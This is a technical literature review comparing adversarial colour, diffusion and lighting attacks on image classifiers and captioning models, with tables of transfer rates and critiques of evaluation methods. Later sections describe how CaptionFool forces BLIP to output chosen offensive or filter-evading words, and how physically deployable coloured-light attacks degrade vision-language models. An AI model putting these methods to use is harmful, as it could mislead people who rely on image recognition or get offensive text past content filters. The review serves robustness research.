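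ACE, the version of AdvCF with a penalty on the curve, transfers much less well than the version with hard limits. With Inception-V3 as the surrogate, Yuan and colleagues measured transfer rates to ResNet-50 of 15.5% for ACE and 47.7% for NCF. The version with hard limits, which reached 37.0% in Zhao and colleagues' tests, would probably also have scored below NCF, but by much less.

NCF's lead over the hue-saturation attack also depends on a longer search. For each photograph, NCF tries 500 palettes and takes 150 gradient steps, then keeps the result that does best against the surrogate. The hue-saturation attack stops at its first success. When Yuan and colleagues limited NCF to the best of 50 palettes, with no gradient steps, the images it made against Inception-V3 transferred 34.3% of the time on average, compared with 39.8% for the hue-saturation attack.

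Yuan and colleagues also tested the images against eleven defences. NCF fooled the defended models 48.1% of the time on average, the hue-saturation attack 38.1% and ColorFool 34.8%. They measured how greyscale conversion affects unaltered photographs, which Zhao and colleagues had not done. It raised VGG-19's error on them from 11.4% to 26.7%. The error on converted images was 31.1% for ColorFool and 27.8% for cAdv, so the conversion removed most of the effect of these two attacks, which keep lightness nearly constant. For NCF, which can change lightness, the error was still 37.9%.

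### Attacks that work inside a diffusion model

ACA and DiffAttack, both from 2023, alter a photograph's representation inside a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion. This kind of model compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder turns latents back into pictures. The attacker compresses the photograph and runs the denoising steps backwards to get a noisy latent that still encodes the photograph. Denoising this latent unchanged would return nearly the same picture, so the attacker first changes it slightly using the surrogate's gradients. The resulting picture may differ from the original in shape, texture and colour. ACA optimises the latent directly. DiffAttack also disturbs the model's attention, which links words in the prompt to regions of the picture, while trying to preserve the layout.

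Later attacks build on this method:

- Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, retrain the diffusion model separately for each photograph. Over 100 rounds, they adjust its weights so that its output fools the surrogate but stays close to the original pixels.
- *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* presents APA, which works in two stages. It trains a small add-on until the diffusion model reproduces the photograph reliably, even from a disturbed latent, and only then changes the latent to fool the surrogate. The APA-SG version estimates the gradients with a shortcut, and APA-GC computes them through every denoising step.
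- Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, generate a new picture from noise. They steer the diffusion model with a prompt that names both the true class and a wrong one, such as "banana and burger".
- Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, change only the coarse patterns in the latent and recompute intermediate steps instead of storing them, which saves memory.
- Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, use no surrogate. They query the target during the last denoising steps and use its confidence scores to choose each change.

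The table gives average transfer success in per cent. A dash means that the researchers did not run the attack in their main comparison.

| New attack | Surrogates | Models tested | Unaltered pictures | Hue-saturation | ReColorAdv | cAdv | ColorFool | ACE | NCF | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | ResNet-18, VGG-19, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 | 6 convolutional, 3 transformers | 11.6 | 39.5 | 29.5 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 21.6 | – | 54.5 |
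| TRAIL | MobileNet-v2, ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 | 6 convolutional, 2 transformers | 9.9 | 30.1 | 26.2 | 31.4 | 23.4 | – | 47.1 | 72.1 |
| APA | MobileViT-S, MobileNet-v2, ResNet-50, ViT-B | 6 convolutional, 4 transformers | 6.6 | 35.6 | – | 29.4 | 19.7 | – | 39.6 | 69.9 (SG), 81.8 (GC) |
| NatADiff | ResNet-50, Inception-v3, ViT-H | 5 convolutional, 4 transformers | 5.4 | – | – | – | – | – | 24.2 | 64.5 |
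| IDATA | ResNet-50, Inception-v3, Swin-B, Mixer-B | 5 convolutional, 4 transformers, 2 MLP-Mixers | 10.5 | – | 33.4 | 33.8 | – | – | – | 55.5 |
| Score-based attack | None for the new attack; the ten other models for NCF | 5 convolutional, 4 transformers, 2 MLP-Mixers | 10.6 | – | – | – | – | – | 41.6 | 87.9, with up to 720 queries |

All the transfer averages here exclude the surrogate model. NatADiff's published averages and IDATA's for Inception-v3 are higher because they include it (contrary to IDATA's column heading). NatADiff's 64.5% is for the version that picks a wrong class similar to the true one. With randomly chosen wrong classes, its average was 57.2%.

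### How the colour attacks rank

NCF had the highest average score of the colour attacks in both later papers that tested it alongside others. The APA paper calls it the most transferable of the attacks that don't use a diffusion model, and reports that APA-SG beat it by 30.2 points and APA-GC by 42.2. ColorFool came last in the TRAIL and APA tests and second to last, ahead of ACE, in the NCF test.

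The gap between NCF and the much simpler hue-saturation attack varies a lot. It was 15 points in NCF's own paper and 17 in TRAIL's, but only 4 in APA's. When the surrogate was ViT-B, a vision transformer, the hue-saturation attack scored slightly higher than NCF, at 36.2% to 35.4%.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, two noise attacks designed for transfer also fooled the target more often than NCF did. PI-FGSM succeeded 55.7% of the time and S²I-FGSM 58.1%, compared with 41.6% for NCF. But NCF's images were closer to real photographs by FID, with a score of 67.6, compared with 94.0 for PI-FGSM and 77.2 for S²I-FGSM (lower is better).

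Colour attacks were least effective against models trained on very large collections of pictures and text. Xue and colleagues had CLIP choose the best-fitting of 1,000 labels for each picture. It mislabelled 30.6% of unaltered pictures. On attack images made against MobileNet-v2, its error rate was 34.2% for ColorFool, 38.2% for NCF, 39.7% for the hue-saturation attack and 69.0% for TRAIL. The researchers also asked LLaVA-1.5, a chat model that accepts images, whether each picture showed its correct label. It wrongly answered no for 6.9% of unaltered pictures, 6.5% of ColorFool's and 24.0% of TRAIL's. All the attacks did worse on LLaVA than on CLIP, perhaps partly because a yes-or-no question that supplies the correct label is easier than choosing from 1,000 labels.

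The diffusion attacks usually beat the colour attacks by a wide margin against defended models. The exception in the APA paper is an adversarially trained vision transformer, which got 8.4% of unaltered pictures wrong. Images made against an ordinary ViT-B fooled it 42.1% of the time with APA-GC, 38.9% with the hue-saturation attack, 35.8% with NCF and 31.2% with ColorFool. APA-GC led the hue-saturation attack by only 3 points here, compared with an average of 39 points across the twelve defences. Adversarial training thus seems to leave transformers vulnerable to colour changes, as it does convolutional networks.

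Pan and colleagues found that purification with DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean images before classification, weakened colour attacks more than one might expect. On images made against Mixer-B, ReColorAdv's success rate on that model fell by 47.8 percentage points and cAdv's by 39.2, compared with 52.4 for the noise attack DI-FGSM and only 6.8 for IDATA. A broad colour change may survive cleaning but no longer fool the model if the original attack had only just changed the label.

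### ColorFool without its queries

ColorFool was designed to query the target model, but in a transfer test it queries the surrogate instead. It stops as soon as an image fools the surrogate. NCF and the diffusion attacks keep optimising, so they tend to fool the surrogate by a wide margin, which helps their images transfer.

Averaged over the four surrogates in the APA paper, ColorFool fooled the model it could query 87.1% of the time, and APA-GC's images fooled models it had never queried 81.8% of the time. An attacker who can send a target hundreds of pictures might do as well with ColorFool as with APA-GC, but without that access APA-GC would do far better. The NCF, TRAIL and APA papers all report ColorFool's score on the surrogate but leave it out of the averages they use to rank attacks. Those averages are a reasonable way to rank transfer attacks, but they don't show that ColorFool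 is weak at the task it was built for.

NCF is the only colour attack in Chen and colleagues' main comparison. They leave out ACE and ColorFool, although ColorFool would have been a natural choice because it queries the target, as their own attack does. NCF had to rely on transfer, while the new attack could query each target up to 720 times per picture. Chen and colleagues state this difference and present it as their method's advantage. In a separate test on ResNet-50, they compared their attack with Latent-HSJA, which also queries the target but, like ColorFool, receives only its labels. When each attack had 360 queries, Latent-HSJA reduced the classifier's accuracy to 37.9% and the new attack reduced it to 20.8%.

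### Does a more visible change explain the success?

Without a common limit on the size of the change, an attack can score higher by altering pictures more. This probably helped NCF beat the older colour attacks. When Yuan and colleagues checked quality with NIMA, NCF's aesthetic score was 4.36, compared with 4.44 for ColorFool and 4.46 for the original photographs. But NIMA is a poor measure of altered colours, and people in the SCOOTER study found NCF's images more obviously modified than those of any other attack, including ACA and DiffAttack.

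The same objection is weaker for APA. The table gives results for images made to attack ResNet-50. LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two pictures look, and is 0 for identical pictures. SSIM compares their structure, and is 1 for identical pictures. APA-GC-P is a version of APA that changes the encoded text prompt instead of the latent.

| Attack | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | Transfer success |
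|---|---|---|---|
| Hue-saturation attack | 0.43 | 0.79 | 36.4% |
| cAdv | 0.15 | 0.98 | 32.0% |
| NCF | 0.40 | 0.83 | 41.9% |
| ACA | 0.37 | 0.61 | 59.5% |
| APA-GC | 0.23 | 0.69 | 88.0% |
| APA-GC-P | 0.09 | 0.82 | 62.1% |

APA-GC transferred more than twice as well as NCF while staying closer to the original by LPIPS. APA-GC-P had the lowest LPIPS in the table and still beat NCF by 20 points on transfer. But by SSIM the diffusion attacks changed the pictures more, because they redraw shapes and textures that a recolouring leaves alone. NCF also had a better FID than APA-GC in the tests by Chen and colleagues (67.6 against 72.0), so its images were closer to real photographs as a set. The APA table covers only the five baselines that transferred best, so it leaves out ColorFool.

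Pan and colleagues come closest to comparing attacks at the same visibility, although they didn't tune the attacks to match. On ResNet-50, ReColorAdv had a transfer rate of 39.4% at an LPIPS of 0.154, cAdv 40.9% at 0.156 and IDATA 62.7% at 0.133. On Inception-v3, the LPIPS values were closer together, between 0.129 and 0.141, and the transfer rates were 24.6%, 20.8% and 37.6%, in the same order. This evidence is limited because IDATA minimises LPIPS as part of its objective and the colour attacks do not. IDATA's changes may therefore be more visible to people than its LPIPS suggests.

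Xue and colleagues varied the amount of noise that TRAIL adds before it redraws a picture. More noise raised the success rate but made the changes more visible, as measured by a lower SSIM. They compare TRAIL with the colour attacks only through example pictures and give no SSIM figures for those attacks.

NatADiff's images can't be scored for similarity to an original because, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge, the attack isn't tied to a starting photograph, while NCF, ACA and DiffAttack are. They also report that visible artefacts inflated the success of some images made against ViT-H with randomly chosen wrong classes. The success rate can also be inflated because a picture made from the prompt "banana and burger" may really contain both. A classifier could then defensibly answer "banana" but would be counted as fooled.

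### Colour alone against colour, shape and texture

The colour attacks have less freedom than the diffusion attacks, which can also change shape and texture. Collins and colleagues attribute NCF's lower transfer to this limit. They didn't try to equalise the attacks' freedom, and neither did the other papers. ReColorAdv adjusts 49,152 numbers but transferred less well than the hue-saturation attack, which adjusts two, so having more numbers to adjust isn't enough by itself for better transfer.

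Another result from Pan and colleagues suggests that the handicap depends on what the classifier has to recognise. They tested cAdv on models trained to name bird species or types of car. It transferred 65.8% of the time on birds and 37.7% on cars, although the error on unaltered pictures was similar (22.4% and 25.1%). One explanation is that plumage helps to identify a bird, whereas most cars come in many colours, but this is tentative because ReColorAdv showed no advantage on birds. With one surrogate, cAdv came within a point of IDATA on birds. But a birdwatcher might also name a different species after such a colour change, in which case the classifier hasn't been fooled.

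Attacks that use a diffusion model don't always beat the older colour attacks by much. In the NatADiff tests, images made against Inception-v3 transferred 27.1% of the time with DiffAttack and 25.6% with NCF. APA's results suggest that its success comes partly from two other techniques. It randomly resizes, pads and brightens the images while computing gradients, so that the attack doesn't depend on details of one model, and it steers each of the last denoising steps. For images made against ResNet-50, APA-SG's transfer rate was 48.3% without these techniques, only about six points above NCF's, and 75.3% with both.

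Experimenters could add random resizing to ReColorAdv or AdvCF too, since both use gradients. The APA paper made a similar adjustment to DiffPGD, a rival diffusion attack, by giving it the momentum-based updates that ACA and APA use. It made no such change to the colour attacks, although NCF already uses momentum.

### Different amounts of computation

NatADiff takes about 103 seconds per picture on an RTX 4090, a fast consumer graphics card. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on different hardware, ColorFool took 40 seconds and AdvCF took 12. Diffusion attacks can also need a lot of memory. Pan and colleagues' memory-saving method cut IDATA's use from 37.9 GB to 13.1 GB, while Yuan and colleagues ran all their experiments on a 12 GB card.

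Xue and colleagues say TRAIL takes no longer than ACA or DiffAttack, but they don't say the same of colour attacks. Giving ColorFool more time wouldn't help it much unless it kept searching after its first success and saved the recolouring that fooled the surrogate most strongly.

### The same baseline with different results

Yuan and colleagues, Collins and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues all ran the older attacks with their default settings. This avoids tuning them badly, but it leaves each attack at the strength its designers chose. Default settings can also differ between implementations. The next table shows results from three papers that made adversarial images against MobileNet-v2 and tested them on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs.

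| Attack | NCF paper | TRAIL paper | APA paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 7.5% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Hue-saturation attack | 39.3% | 35.8% | 53.2% |
| cAdv | 39.1% | 33.4% | 39.6% |
| ColorFool | 24.5% | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| NCF | 66.2% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

NCF's results in the two papers agree to within half a point, despite its random draws. The hue-saturation attack's results differ by more than 17 points, which is too much to be chance with 1,000 pictures. The programs probably drew their shifts from different ranges. NCF's lead over the hue-saturation attack on this pair of models is therefore 13 points in one paper and 30 in the other.

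The NCF, APA and TRAIL papers report similar transfer rates for ColorFool, but they differ on how often it fools the model it attacks directly. For MobileNet-v2, that rate was 93.2% in the NCF paper, 93.3% in the APA paper and 65.0% in the TRAIL paper. Xue and colleagues may have allowed fewer trials. Zhao and colleagues, who allowed 500 trials, had earlier reported a higher transfer rate. With Inception-V3 as the surrogate, ColorFool fooled ResNet-50 41.6% of the time in their tests, compared with 25.3% for Yuan and colleagues.

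Models with the same name can differ too. Inception-v3 misclassified 19.9% of the unaltered pictures in the TRAIL tests and 4.8% in the APA tests, possibly because the researchers used different weights or image sizes. Images that NCF made using MobileNet-v2 fooled Inception-v3 48.5% of the time in the TRAIL tests and 33.6% in the APA tests. Subtracting the errors on unaltered pictures leaves 28.6 and 28.8 points, so almost all of the gap comes from pictures the model already got wrong.

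### What a sound comparison would hold equal

A fair test would give every attack the same access. It would compare ColorFool with other attacks that query the target, allow each the same number of queries, and separate attacks that use only labels from those that use confidence scores. In a transfer test, every attack would continue after its first success and keep its best result against the surrogate. Each attack would also get the same computing time, and those that use gradients would get the same random resizing and momentum.

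A fair comparison would test all the attacks on the same copies of the same models. It would calculate the success rate only on photographs that every model classified correctly before the attack, and people would confirm that the altered pictures still deserved their original labels. Attacks that choose colours at random would need several runs.

Visibility is harder to equalise, because LPIPS, SSIM and FID rank the attacks differently. Zhao and colleagues matched the attacks on transfer, but experimenters could instead run each attack at several strengths, have people rate the images without seeing the originals, and compare success rates at the same rating. Most of the attacks have a setting that adjusts their strength, such as AdvCF's ε, ReColorAdv's colour limit or the amount of noise in TRAIL.

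To separate the effect of colour from that of shape and texture, experimenters could also take an image from APA or TRAIL, keep its *a* and *b* channels, which hold the colour, and replace its lightness channel with the original photograph's. This would restore most of the original outlines and fine detail. If the hybrid images transferred no better than cAdv's, which also keep the original lightness, the diffusion attacks' lead would come from changes that a colour attack isn't allowed to make.

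## How do these attacks score as baselines on captioning models?

A captioning model describes a picture in a sentence, so an attacker can't check whether a label has changed. In the main comparison, from 2025, the hue-saturation attack, ColorFool and AdvCF all lowered the scores for how closely captions match human ones, but a newer relighting attack, LightD, usually lowered them further. It is hard to tell how much of the drop reflects real mistakes, because a model also loses points when it correctly names a colour that the attack has changed.

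### From a picture to a sentence

Most captioning models have two parts. An encoder turns the picture into a set of numbers, and a decoder uses them to write a sentence one word at a time. At each step, the decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the picture and the words so far. If it gives "a" a probability of 0.9, then "red" 0.5, then "bus" 0.8, the phrase "a red bus" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36.

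Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, used gradients to find faint noise that makes a chosen sentence the captioning model's most likely output. In one example, the model captioned a photograph of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". It produced exactly the chosen sentence for 95.8% of the pictures.

They also tried attacking only the encoder, as if it were an ordinary classifier. Two standard noise attacks made it give the chosen label every time, but the caption mentioned that label, or a broader category such as "food" for broccoli, in only 22.4% and 34.5% of cases. So an attack's success rate on a classifier does not reliably predict its effect on captions.

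### How researchers score a caption

Test collections such as MSCOCO come with about five human captions per photograph. Researchers compare the model's caption with these reference captions, usually with five measures:

- BLEU counts how many of the caption's words, or short runs of words, also appear in the references.
- METEOR lines up individual words and gives credit for similar meanings.
- ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that both sentences contain in the same order.
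- CIDEr compares runs of words but gives more weight to rare ones, and its score can exceed 1.
- SPICE compares the objects, their attributes and the relations between them.

A good caption scores high, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The score is useful mainly in comparison with the score on unaltered pictures, because there are many correct ways to describe a picture. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave two models the same unaltered photographs, the two sets of captions had a single-word BLEU score of only 0.649 against each other.

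### cAdv changes one word

cAdv, which recolours a picture by adjusting the hints to a colourisation network, was an early colour attack on captions. Bhattad and colleagues ran it on a captioning model built from convolutional layers, using photographs from MSCOCO. They tried to change the second word of the caption to "dog" or "bird" and keep the rest the same. This is harder than spoiling the caption in any way at all, because a new second word can alter every word that follows.

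The attack minimises the sum, over all word positions w, of:

J(F(x′)_w, t_w)

Here t_w is the word the attacker wants at position w, F(x′)_w is the model's probabilities for the word at that position, and J is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the wanted word's probability. If the wanted word is "dog", that position adds 4.6 to the loss when the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.01, and 0.1 when the probability is 0.9. The search stops when the model produces the whole target caption in consecutive steps.

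cAdv started from 50 colour hints when attacking classifiers. For captions, Bhattad and colleagues supplied the original colours everywhere as the starting hints. They report that the attack worked without visible artefacts. Their example pictures show that a recolouring can force a chosen word into the caption, but the paper gives no success rate.

The hue-saturation attack would probably do badly at this task. When Bhattad and colleagues used it to make ImageNet classifiers output chosen labels, it succeeded only 1.20% of the time. It has only two numbers to adjust, so it is better suited to tests in which any wrong answer counts.

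### Adapting the colour attacks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, compared their attack, LightD, with six others on the captioning models CLIPCap, BLIP and BLIP-2, which date from 2021 to 2023. Three of the six are colour attacks, which they call SemanticAdv, ColorFool and AdvCF. The other three mainly change light or detail. They are EdgeFool, ALA and Jadena, which adjusts exposure and adds noise.

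"SemanticAdv" here is the hue-saturation attack. The paper cites Hosseini and Poovendran for it and describes it as based on shape bias, which was their starting point. It cites Joshi and colleagues' attribute attack only as related work and doesn't cite Qiu and colleagues at all. "AdvCF" is the colour-curve attack. The paper cites the final 2023 version, so it should be the one with hard limits.

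Five of these six attacks were designed for classifiers and normally aim to change the label. Jadena was designed to hide objects from models that look for the main object several photographs have in common. Yang and colleagues gave all six a new goal that suits sentences. The adapted attacks try to maximise:

CE(x′, T) + CS(x′, x)

CE is the captioning model's loss on T, the correct caption written by a human. It rises as the model assigns that caption a lower probability for the altered picture x′. CS is the cosine similarity between CLIP's encodings of the altered and original pictures, and is meant to keep them alike. The paper gives no weights for the two terms. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, while the caption loss has no upper limit, so an attack can probably raise the objective more by spoiling the caption than by preserving the picture.

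AdvCF needs little change, because it already follows the gradient of a loss. ColorFool and the hue-saturation attack need more, because their original versions use only the predicted label and stop as soon as it changes. To maximise the new goal, they need its value for each attempt, which depends on the model's word probabilities and the correct caption. Yang and colleagues don't explain whether the two attacks still draw colours at random or now use gradients, or how many trials they run.

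If ColorFool searches for the highest loss and no longer stops at the first success, it will probably end up with the stronger colours of its later trials more often, which could also affect how the pictures look.

### How LightD relights a picture

LightD tries to fool the model by changing the light in a scene:

1. GPT-4o looks at the photograph and picks two colours and a direction for the light.
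2. A simple program draws a "lighting image" that fades from the first colour to the second in that direction.
3. IC-Light, a diffusion model for relighting photographs, applies this light to the original.
4. The attack uses gradients to adjust the two colours and the balance between them.
5. It then adjusts the lighting image itself. At each step it resizes the lighting image to five different sizes, relights the photograph with each, and combines the gradients.

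Step 5 gives the attack far more freedom than step 4 because the lighting image no longer has to be a smooth fade between two colours. Yang and colleagues tested the steps separately on BLIP-2. The table compares those results with those of the colour attacks on 1,000 MSCOCO photographs.

| Attack on BLIP-2 | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 0.757 | 0.280 | 0.592 | 1.330 | 0.225 |
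| Hue-saturation attack | 0.638 | 0.220 | 0.496 | 0.835 | 0.167 |
| ColorFool | 0.665 | 0.236 | 0.527 | 0.979 | 0.179 |
| AdvCF | 0.619 | 0.218 | 0.498 | 0.850 | 0.165 |
| LightD, without step 5 | 0.692 | 0.247 | 0.551 | 1.136 | 0.195 |
| LightD, one size in step 5 | 0.616 | 0.217 | 0.511 | 0.954 | 0.174 |
| LightD, full attack | 0.605 | 0.204 | 0.483 | 0.811 | 0.156 |

Choosing the colours of the light was a weaker attack than any of the three recolourings. With step 5 but only one size, LightD still trailed the hue-saturation attack and AdvCF on three of the five measures. Using five sizes put it ahead, and the paper describes them only as part of LightD. AdvCF could probably use a similar technique, so LightD's small lead on BLIP-2 may come more from the optimisation than from any special weakness of captioning models to light.

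Using GPT-4o to choose the starting colours also made little difference to the attack's strength. The CIDEr score was 0.811 with GPT-4o's colours and 0.829 with random ones.

### Results on three captioning models

The next table gives each attack's CIDEr and NIQE scores on MSCOCO. NIQE is an automatic measure of image quality that doesn't use the original image. Lower scores on both are better for the attacker.

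| Attack | CLIPCap | BLIP | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 1.094 / 9.53 | 1.355 / 5.79 | 1.330 / 9.52 |
| Hue-saturation attack | 0.463 / 9.48 | 0.840 / 5.67 | 0.835 / 9.31 |
| ColorFool | 0.590 / 9.68 | 0.961 / 5.83 | 0.979 / 9.71 |
| AdvCF | 0.390 / 9.79 | 0.886 / 5.82 | 0.850 / 9.89 |
| EdgeFool | 0.200 / 20.00 | 0.619 / 8.31 | 0.899 / 11.97 |
| ALA | 0.839 / 9.81 | 1.251 / 5.79 | 1.178 / 9.65 |
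| Jadena | 0.582 / 20.39 | 1.021 / 9.91 | 0.927 / 19.82 |
| LightD | 0.211 / 8.65 | 0.502 / 9.78 | 0.811 / 8.35 |

LightD's lead over the colour attacks was large on CLIPCap and BLIP but small on BLIP-2, the newest of the three. On BLIP-2, the hue-saturation attack reduced CIDEr by 37% and LightD reduced it by 39%. The pattern was the same on two other photograph collections, Flickr8K and Flickr30K. On BLIP with Flickr8K, LightD reduced CIDEr from 0.844 to 0.193, and the best colour attack reduced it to 0.445. On BLIP-2, the scores were 0.503 with LightD and 0.542 with the best colour attack. EdgeFool slightly beat LightD on CLIPCap with MSCOCO, on both CIDEr and SPICE.

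Of the three colour attacks, ColorFool had the weakest effect on CIDEr in all nine combinations of model and collection. AdvCF had the strongest effect in five and the hue-saturation attack in four. ColorFool may have had less effect because it leaves people unchanged. Many of these photographs show people, and a model that still recognises "a man" and what he is doing gets most of the caption right.

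Yang and colleagues report average scores but no success rate, so a 37% drop could mean that the model got about a third of the pictures badly wrong or described nearly all of them slightly less well. The comparison also leaves out cAdv, which researchers had already run on a captioning model, and Natural Color Fool, the colour attack with the best average transfer to classifiers.

### What the image-quality scores miss

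Yang and colleagues conclude from NIQE scores that LightD's images look natural. The images scored better than the unaltered photographs for CLIPCap and BLIP-2, but much worse for BLIP (9.78 compared with 5.79 on MSCOCO, and 9.82 compared with 5.62 on Flickr30K).

NIQE is also poor at detecting unnatural colour. The hue-saturation attack's images scored better than the untouched photographs in all nine captioning tests, although people can clearly see that such pictures have been modified. In its standard form, NIQE uses patterns of brightness, so a green face doesn't necessarily worsen a picture's score.

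Even the unaltered MSCOCO photographs had a NIQE score of 9.53 in the CLIPCap test and 5.79 in the BLIP test. NIQE depends only on the picture, so the tests must have used different photographs or prepared them differently, for instance at another size. NIQE scores therefore can't be safely compared across models. Yang and colleagues also show example pictures, but they didn't ask people to rate the images.

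### Answering questions about a picture

BLIP and BLIP-2 can also do visual question answering, which means answering questions about a photograph, such as how many people it shows. Yang and colleagues tested this task on MSCOCO and on DAQUAR, a smaller collection of questions and answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by NIQE.

| Attack | BLIP, MSCOCO | BLIP, DAQUAR | BLIP-2, MSCOCO | BLIP-2, DAQUAR |
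|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 86.5 / 5.79 | 24.2 / 7.05 | 56.8 / 9.52 | 15.9 / 8.83 |
| Hue-saturation attack | 61.2 / 5.66 | 12.2 / 10.00 | 42.9 / 9.39 | 6.9 / 8.61 |
| ColorFool | 68.8 / 5.80 | 15.5 / 9.88 | 44.0 / 9.72 | 8.7 / 8.82 |
| AdvCF | 62.2 / 5.78 | 12.7 / 9.34 | 44.3 / 18.11 | 8.9 / 8.94 |
| EdgeFool | 58.5 / 7.58 | 19.8 / 10.48 | 51.1 / 13.39 | 14.2 / 8.22 |
| ALA | 79.8 / 5.95 | 18.4 / 8.96 | 51.1 / 10.08 | 12.0 / 8.76 |
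| Jadena | 75.2 / 9.90 | 18.1 / 10.55 | 48.5 / 19.96 | 12.4 / 23.78 |
| LightD | 58.3 / 5.72 | 11.7 / 8.91 | 40.3 / 8.24 | 8.5 / 8.39 |

The hue-saturation attack was the strongest of the three colour attacks in every column. It beat LightD on BLIP-2 with DAQUAR, which contradicts the paper's claim that LightD performed best on both models and both datasets. In the other columns, LightD beat it by less than three percentage points.

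The paper also reports WUPS, which gives credit for answers close in meaning to the right one. On WUPS, the hue-saturation attack also narrowly beat LightD on BLIP with DAQUAR, at 0.201 to 0.207. But both models answered few DAQUAR questions correctly even without an attack, so the DAQUAR results are weak evidence for any ranking.

### When "a green bus" is the right answer

The reference captions describe the original photographs. If an attack turns a red bus green and the model writes "a green bus on the street", the caption is correct, but it loses points against the reference "a red bus on the street". Five of its six words match, but only three of its five pairs of neighbouring words do, because "a green" and "green bus" are not in the reference. SPICE extracts four facts from the reference: there is a bus, there is a street, the bus is red, and the bus is on the street. The green-bus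 caption matches three of them.

Yang and colleagues score every attack against the original captions and don't check whether the new captions are true of the altered pictures. The same problem affects visual question answering. If an attack turns a bus green and the question is "What colour is the bus?", a model that correctly answers "green" gets no credit.

Captions that correctly name the new colours probably don't explain the whole drop in scores. On CLIPCap, the hue-saturation attack lowered BLEU from 0.738 to 0.538. If those figures count single words, as their size suggests, about two more words in every ten failed to match the reference captions. Short captions rarely contain two colour words, and many contain none. On BLIP-2 the loss was nearer one word in eight, so correct new colours could account for a larger share. EdgeFool keeps the original colours and still had a strong effect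 on CLIPCap and BLIP, which is some evidence that captioning models do make real mistakes.

LightD has a similar problem with darkness. It prompts GPT-4o for light that makes objects hard to tell apart and obscures details, and suggests dark colours such as black. If the result is too dark for a person to make out the bus, a caption that omits the bus isn't wrong. Only human viewers could judge whether LightD's images still show the same content.

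A simple control would be to ask people to caption the altered pictures and score the model against those captions. Experimenters could also remove colour words from the model's captions and the reference captions before scoring. They could recolour the pictures just as strongly at random to learn how much of the drop in score comes from the search for harmful colours. *ColorBench* (2025), a test of how well models understand colour, measures robustness with multiple-choice questions about a picture and nine recoloured versions of it. Recolouring doesn't change the right answer to a question such as how many buses there are.

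### Forcing a chosen caption

This ambiguity disappears when the attacker chooses the caption in advance. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) makes BLIP write "a picture of a" followed by a word of the attacker's choice, such as "balloon", an insult or a slang term that content filters may miss. The attack changes 7 of the 577 patches into which BLIP divides a picture, or about 1.2%. It finds the patches that most often receive the most attention from BLIP across a small set of photographs, then uses gradients to fill them with a pattern that makes the chosen words likely. The same pattern works on photographs outside that set.

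Parekh tested each word on 50 MSCOCO pictures. With seven patches, the attack's average success rate was 94% for harmless words, 96% for offensive words and 95% for slang. With three patches, the rate for harmless words fell to 52%. "A picture of a balloon" cannot correctly describe 50 unrelated photographs, so these figures are much clearer evidence of error than a fall in CIDEr.

CaptionFool and the colour attacks have different goals, so we can't conclude from these scores that patches are a better attack than recolouring. CaptionFool puts no limit on how strongly it changes the chosen patches and doesn't try to look natural, while the colour attacks must keep the whole picture plausible. CaptionFool also needs BLIP's parameters, and Parekh tested no other model.

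### Newer models

None of the three colour attacks seems to have been tested on the multimodal models of 2026. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) still uses BLIP as its captioning target and scores the captions by overlap. In *DarkLLM* (2026), which includes commercial models, an earlier method called M-Attack produced the intended caption content 34% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 42% on Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models can therefore still be attacked through the image, but these results don't establish how they respond to recolouring.

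The nearest evidence is from an attack that uses coloured light. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) add a half-transparent coloured triangle to a photograph and use a genetic algorithm to choose its shape, position and colour. An attacker can produce the same effect in a real scene with a torch, a stencil and a sheet of coloured plastic. The triangle cut the accuracy of four versions of CLIP from 93–98% to 11–36%. They also gave the pictures to captioning models and had a language model score the results. Scores fell by about 28% for OpenFlamingo, 21% for BLIP-2 and 15% for the larger LLaVA-1.6.

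Their baselines were other lighting attacks, including the one in *When Lighting Deceives* (2025). That paper also reports results for lighting it labels "random". LLaVA-1.5's score fell by 9.6 points under random lighting and by 14.9 under the best lighting the attack found. OpenFlamingo's score fell by 3.9 and 16.3 points respectively. The share of the damage that comes from optimisation can therefore vary widely between models, and the LightD tables don't give this breakdown for the colour attacks.
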